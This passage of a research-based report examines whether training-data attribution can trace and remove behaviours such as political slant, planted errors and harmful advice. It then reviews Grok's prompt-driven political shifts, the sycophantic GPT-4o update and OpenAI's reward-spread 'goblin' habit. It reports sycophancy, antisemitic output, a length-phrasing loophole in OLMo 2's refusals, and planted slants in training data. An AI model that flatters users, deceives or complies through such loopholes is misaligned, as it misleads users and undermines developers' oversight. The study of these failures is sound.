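Even if fine-tuning taught a model a behaviour, deleting a few percent of the examples may not undo it. Suppose that adding 50 slanted answers to a neutral dataset is enough to give a model a slant, and that the model's actual fine-tuning data contains 2,000 of them. Someone trying to remove the slant by deleting data would have to find nearly all 2,000, because any 50 left behind could still produce it.

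| Share of slanted answers deleted | Answers left | Compared with the 50 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,900 | 38 times |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 times |
| 90% | 200 | 4 times |
| 98% | 40 | Too few |

Real behaviours level off as slanted training examples are added, although they don't start at an exact number. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, 52 slanted answers about Joe Biden had almost as much effect as 1,040. This suggests that randomly deleting 95% of the 1,040 answers would lower the share of the model's answers that are negative by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

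Redundancy also breaks the assumption that the examples' individual effects add up to their combined effect. The 1,040 answers together cause the whole slant, but removing any one of them would have almost no effect, so each one's true score is close to zero, and so is the sum of the scores. Even a perfect measurement of every example's separate effect would therefore fail to identify these answers as the cause.

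Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this account directly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) produced about the same rate. Deleting a random 20% barely changed the rate, as the account predicts, since the remaining 4,720 examples were 16 times the 295 that had been enough.

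Deleting the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate only to about 40%. But deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, so the scores did capture real differences between examples. The researchers repeated each test with 12 different random settings, so these differences are unlikely to be chance. They also trained models on separate tenths of the data. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower.

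Attribution can therefore work well for choosing which examples to train on but poorly for removing a behaviour. Rosser and Lee's control, which deleted examples at random, fits the same explanation. It removed half of the risky advice but only about a quarter of the misaligned answers. However, the number of risky examples left does not fully explain the results. EK-FAC left fewer of them than the activation method did, but twice as many misaligned answers remained, so the examples it left must have had a stronger effect.

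Pretraining data appears to be even more redundant. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the text that leads Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters to develop induction heads, parts of the network that continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text. Removing the most influential examples, up to 10% of those in the period when the heads develop, delayed the heads, while removing random examples did not. But the models reached about the same level in the end. The heads still developed when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the examples in that period. These models are very small, and almost any text can teach such a basic skill, so the data behind a political position might be less redundant.

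### Redundancy also hides the cause

Repetition makes the responsible examples harder to find as well as to remove. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. They knew which documents taught each fact and measured what share of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

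When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a gradient method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding documents that looked like the test questions but had irrelevant content reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. A simple search for shared words did well throughout because every invented function had a distinctive name, a marker that political opinions rarely have.

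The researchers traced much of the problem to how the methods average over a document. Only a few tokens state the fact, and the scores of all the other tokens outweigh theirs. The loss makes this worse, because the gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the tokens that state the fact score close to zero, which is probably why repetition does so much harm.

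Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Some earlier failures may therefore be due to poor methods rather than a limit on what attribution can do. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found, in *IF-Guide*, that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records. They developed a version that identifies harmful tokens so that training can suppress them.

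### When deletion works

Deletion works best when few examples support the behaviour. *DATE-LM* describes models trained on planted errors, such as the claim that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. The models repeated the errors less often after being retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject, which can be a large part of what a dataset contains about that subject.

Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that were half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or mathematical mistakes. Deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced malicious answers in every case. As in Rosser and Lee's control, the methods had an advantage because they could in principle delete the entire harmful half. The methods that needed less compute were less reliable when the training data looked unlike the test questions,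 and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

They also tested a real set of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2 7B on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest taught it to follow instructions as well as training on the full set did. Its malice score was very low in both cases, at 0.8 out of 100 with the 5% and 2.3 with the full set.

The most impressive tracing success involves a behaviour that is harder to explain by a small number of examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody planted. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

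The researchers collected 150 requests of this kind and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the harmful answers and the refusals. They then calculated the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences matched. In the top pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with an offensive request and the rejected one was a refusal.

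| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

The last figure is the best result from several ways of choosing the four models. Achieving it probably also required deleting much more data, because more than a third of the pairs would include at least one of the four if all 20 models appeared equally often. Swapping the answers made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

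Deleting the top 30,000 pairs had an effect even though it removed only 8% of the data, less than the 10% that failed in Rosser and Lee's experiment. This is probably because the dataset also contained pairs that marked a refusal as the better answer. If, for example, 40,000 pairs favoured compliance and 30,000 favoured refusal, deleting 30,000 of the first kind would leave 10,000 for compliance and 30,000 for refusal. Swapping the preferred answer in those pairs instead would leave 10,000 for compliance and 60,000 for refusal, which fits the larger effect of swapping.

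The effect of deleting examples of a behaviour depends both on how many similar examples remain and on how much other training pushes the opposite way. OLMo 2 had learned to refuse these requests before preference training, so removing the bad pairs let it keep refusing. Olmo 3's liberal lean seems to have been there before fine-tuning, so deleting fine-tuning examples could not bring back a neutral model.

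### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

If opposition matters, rewriting the influential examples should work better than removing them. Luo and colleagues tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by influence and deleted it, doubled its weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Most of the tests measured whether a model responds that a question has no known answer when that is the case.

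Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers moved all four models in the intended direction, generally by more than rewriting random examples did. The models changed most on the kinds of unanswerable question the researchers had used to select the examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives the average score on five safety tests, where 1 is safest.

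| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples predicted to support refusal most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Deleted | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Weight doubled | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.55, so most of the damage did not require attribution. Rewriting influential examples lowered it further on average, although random ones did more damage on one of the five tests. Rewriting examples to refuse helped modestly, and only when the examples were influential. It also made the model worse at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous.

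Rewriting an example removes it and adds an opposing one, and adding examples is an easier way to shift a model than removing them. In the earlier example with 2,000 slanted answers, deleting 100 would leave the data entirely one-sided, while rewriting those 100 to favour the other side would leave 1,900 against 100. By the formula for conflicting claims, the best probability for the original side would then be 95% instead of 100%. The shift in OLMo 2 was much larger, probably because few of its other examples concerned refusals, so 2.5% of the whole set had a large influence on that subject.

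### How little of this concerns politics

Most of these studies measured harmful advice, refusals or invented facts. Kowal and colleagues used a dataset of "misaligned opinions", but they scored the models for malice and flattery rather than political slant. Most research on political training data has not involved retraining models. Ceron and colleagues, for example, found correlations between corpora and models' stances, but these do not identify which documents produced a stance.

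Rosser and Lee's study is the main exception. It ranked and deleted training examples to target a liberal lean and friendliness to the Chinese government. Neither attempt clearly beat deleting examples at random. Redundancy among political examples can't fully explain this, because the liberal lean also appeared after training on programming problems alone, and that training set may have contained few or no political examples.

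*f-INE* (2025) instead introduced the slant deliberately. For each subject, including Joe Biden, it added 50 negative answers written by Yan and colleagues to LIMA's 1,000 general examples. It then estimated how much individual examples influenced the model's answers to ten two-option questions about that subject. The method treats influence as uncertain because it varies from one training run to the next.

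A planted slant of this kind should be easier to trace and delete than most, since the slanted answers are few, recent and all about one person. None of this is true of a lean acquired from millions of web pages. Influence scores from one model may also be of little use for another. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different models were sometimes negatively correlated, and that deletion generally worked best with the model's own scores. Outside researchers who traced a slant in Olmo's published data would therefore learn only a limited amount about which documents caused a similar slant in a commercial model.

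## What developers report, and why it differs from the experiments

A commercial developer that wants to change a model's slant can alter any of the training data and retrain the model. Even so, Elon Musk has complained about the politics of Grok, the chatbot developed by his company xAI, since shortly after its release in late 2023. OpenAI has published two accounts of habits it accidentally trained into its models. Neither company has said how many training examples were involved, so these cases are less exact than the experiments, but they concern much larger models.

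### Musk's complaints and the plan to rewrite the data

In December 2023, conservatives complained that Grok, Musk's new chatbot, gave left-wing answers. Musk agreed and blamed its training text. According to Musk Watch, he wrote that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense" and that Grok would get better. Ceron and colleagues counted more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they examined, which gives his explanation some support.

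*Grok Grok*, an essay about Grok 3 on the forum LessWrong, describes the model's lean as an alignment failure, saying xAI was unable to overcome the tendencies in its training data. A commenter disagreed, arguing that it is easy to make a model play a Republican, and guessed that xAI had not tried. The commenter thought Musk had assumed that rival companies made their models progressive through deliberate fine-tuning, and so had only told his staff to leave that step out. A model trained this way would keep whatever lean it had picked up from web text.

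xAI did give political guidance to its "AI tutors", the people who review Grok's answers for post-training. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, describes a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Tutors also learned that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but should not pretend that both sides have merit when they don't.

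BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of the investigation, gives examples from the training document. If a user asked whether white people can be affected by racism, the answer had to be "a hard yes", and an answer about the effect of racism on marginalised groups counted as a violation. The earlier calculation for reward models showed that consistent judgements of this kind can shift an assistant considerably. The effect on Grok depends on how many such answers the tutors judged and how much weight xAI gave them, but neither figure is public.

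In June 2025, after Grok answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then announced that xAI would use its next model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, then train a new model on the result. He also asked users of X, his social network, to submit "divisive facts" for the training, The Decoder reports. In Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury said changing the training data in this way would be "fairly expensive".

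If Grok's corpus resembled the open ones, only about 5% of its documents would be political, so most of this rewriting would not directly affect slant. Rewriting the political documents could still have a strong effect, because each rewritten document removes one argument and adds another. The quality of the new text would matter too. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the "facts" that users submitted, including the false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used these submissions.

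### Prompt changes and training changes

Most of the documented changes to Grok in 2025 were to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. Changing the system prompt requires no training data because it leaves the model's parameters as they were. The table draws on Czopek's timeline and The Decoder's reporting, including *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

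| Date in 2025 | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (later withdrawn) | Prompt |
| May | Give a specific response on a political topic, after which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (later withdrawn) | Prompt |
| June | Plan to rewrite the corpus and retrain | Training, unconfirmed |
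| 4–6 July | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Prompt |
| 9 July | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | Training |
| 11 July | Be more independent, and don't blindly trust mainstream media | Prompt |
| 15 July | Allow "politically incorrect" answers again | Prompt |

The changes in early July quickly had a visible effect. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users were seeing a rightward tilt in Grok's answers, including one that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The same day, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Adolf Hitler. The prompt is the most likely cause but perhaps not the only one, because Musk's announcement on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" may refer to more than the prompt.

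xAI and Musk explained the episode in several ways. According to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), a statement posted from Grok's account said that xAI could quickly update the model where its training needed improvement. Musk said that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked, and, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports, he later blamed "a system prompt regression". Private Eye quotes him as admitting that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both the "woke" answers he disliked and "mechahitler", the name Grok had given itself.

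Grok 4 then developed a problem without any political instruction. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, but that it was an xAI product, so it searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. xAI added another line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

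### The New York Times test

Reporters at *The New York Times* measured the effect of the prompts directly by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They sent each question through Grok's API, its interface for programmers, along with one of the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates.

According to the result FlowingData quotes, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right by 11 July, especially on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that the answers became increasingly conservative from May onwards, except for a brief period after the antisemitic posts.

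Some of the changes were complete reversals. Grok declined to answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it had the May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July it described the number of genders as "potentially infinite", and by 11 July its answer was two. The version that xAI sold to businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

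The reporters varied the prompt, so their test doesn't show how much training data it takes to move Grok. It suggests that a few sentences of instructions can do what hundreds of fine-tuning examples do in the experiments, at least while the instructions are in place. It also shows how poorly such instructions control the direction of the shift, since answers to about 14 of the 41 questions moved left. Chance may explain some of those changes, but it would not explain why most of them concerned the same group of subjects.

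### Grok in 2026

xAI didn't disclose Grok 4's training data or methods at launch, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, so outsiders can judge the effect of its training only from its answers. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by a company that sells tools for testing models, compared Grok 4 with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on a seven-point scale. Grok was to the right of most of its rivals but still left of centre. xAI has since promoted a newer version as the only "non-woke" platform, as Miller reports for Fox News.

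Grok 4.3 often gave only left-leaning arguments in *The Washington Post*'s test in June 2026, but Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans in Convovo's election test that October. The October result depended on how the researchers asked. 林 describes a follow-up in which they switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. The consumer chat apps for both models also refused the original question.

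The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the search results or the missing list of names produced Grok's Republican choices. The researchers also added no system prompt, but each request to Grok still contained about 1,240 tokens that they couldn't read or remove. Some of this text may only have described the search tool. If it included political instructions, however, even a test with no added prompt would measure the effect of those instructions as well as Grok's training. The same may be true of the business version that the *Times* tested.

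### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's two accounts concern training. One, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

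The reward formula from the section on preference training shows how this could happen without any flattering text in the training data. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, user feedback scores it 0.3 higher, and the model initially gives each equally often. With the penalty β set at 0.1, training on the main signal alone would reduce flattering answers to 12%. If the developer gives each signal half the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher overall, and its share rises to 62%. OpenAI has not published the real weights or the number of ratings.

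OpenAI did not test the model for sycophancy before release. Its other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. It then restored the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and prompts.

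### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it came mostly from responses to users who had chosen a playful "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in them as in other responses.

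OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't state how much higher the scores were or how many examples were involved.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which the model learned the habit from rewards, wrote answers that contained it, and was then trained on some of those answers.

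In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the habit increased again. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. A political preference could spread through the same loop and would be much harder to notice than a sudden increase in mentions of goblins.

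### Why a shift looks easier in an experiment

Researchers have shifted models' politics with a few hundred examples, while Musk found it hard to give Grok the politics he wanted. A difference in method explains part of this apparent conflict. The researchers retrained their models, while most of the documented changes to Grok were to its prompts. Perplexity and Microsoft published how much data they used to retrain DeepSeek-R1, but those amounts are not estimates of the minimum needed.

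An experiment usually succeeds if a model's average answer moves in the intended direction, whereas a developer wants a particular position on each subject. If a change has a 95% chance of moving each of 41 answers the right way, and the answers move independently, all 41 will move as intended only about 12% of the time.

The evidence for this explanation is good. In the *Times* test, prompts that moved most answers to the right moved many others to the left. Chen and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on right-leaning answers about immigration moved it to the left on crime. Paschalides and colleagues could separate the left from the centre but not neighbouring positions on the same side. Musk's complaint was also about hitting a target between two extremes.

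Side effects could make developers more cautious. Experts told The American Prospect (2025) that xAI was almost certainly using fine-tuning, a new system prompt or both. The American Prospect argues that the effects of such changes are hard to contain because concepts are associated with one another inside a model. Experiments with narrow training data support this argument: the slant often spread to other subjects, and some models became more extreme.

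There is less evidence that changing a model's slant makes it less accurate. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can increase errors elsewhere, which would be a risk for a developer who trained on users' "divisive facts". But Perplexity reported no loss in mathematics or reasoning after retraining R1, and most experiments with political data did not test general accuracy. A change in slant can still alter particular factual answers, as happened with Grok's answers about violence.

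Later training might also hide or undo an earlier change. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference, especially in larger models. This would be a problem for Musk's plan to rewrite the pretraining corpus, because the new model would still need post-training. However, no direct evidence from Grok supports this explanation, and the goblin habit is a counterexample. Later training on the model's own answers probably strengthened it, and it appeared in GPT-5.5 even though OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality.

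Part of the difference also comes from how slant is measured, and the evidence for this is strong. Grok's apparent politics in 2026 ranged from frequently left-leaning to overwhelmingly Republican, depending on the version and the test. A researcher asks the same few hundred questions before and after training, while the public can judge a developer by any answer that someone posts online. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would occur about 500 times a week. An experiment with 200 questions would almost certainly miss it.

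### Why developers rely on data they cannot trace

Developers also rely mainly on training data to change a model, though attribution studies often fail to find the examples behind a behaviour, largely because many examples teach the same thing. A few hundred new examples can add a slant, but removing a slant may require finding thousands of similar examples, as Paulo and colleagues' experiment with bad career advice suggests.

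That experiment used a small model and planted advice, so it is only indirect evidence about politics. Redundancy also can't fully explain the failed attempt to filter a liberal lean out of Olmo 3, because the lean appeared even when the training examples were all about programming.

The goblin case suggests another reason. OpenAI traced the creature words to a reward, which it could examine because it had kept answers from training and could compare their scores. Searching only the fine-tuning data would have found the words but not the reward that had put them there. The words were also unusually easy to search for. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so its account does not show whether filtering the data would have been enough.

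### How companies explain their models

Companies have reason to prefer explanations that make them look less responsible, such as that a model's slant comes from the internet or that its posts are hard to control. xAI blamed individual employees for the prompt changes of February and May 2025, and Musk attributed Grok's antisemitic posts of July partly to manipulation by users. Yet xAI had instructed Grok in its published prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated, and Snoswell considers this instruction a likely key factor.

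This circumstantial evidence shows that Musk's public explanations were incomplete, but not that xAI could easily have produced the Grok he wanted. OpenAI's accounts are more credible in one respect, because the company admitted that its own rewards and its decision to release the GPT-4o update were at fault. But flattery and goblins are safer subjects for a company than politics, because an equally detailed account of how its rewards had moved a model to the left or right would give critics much more to use against it.
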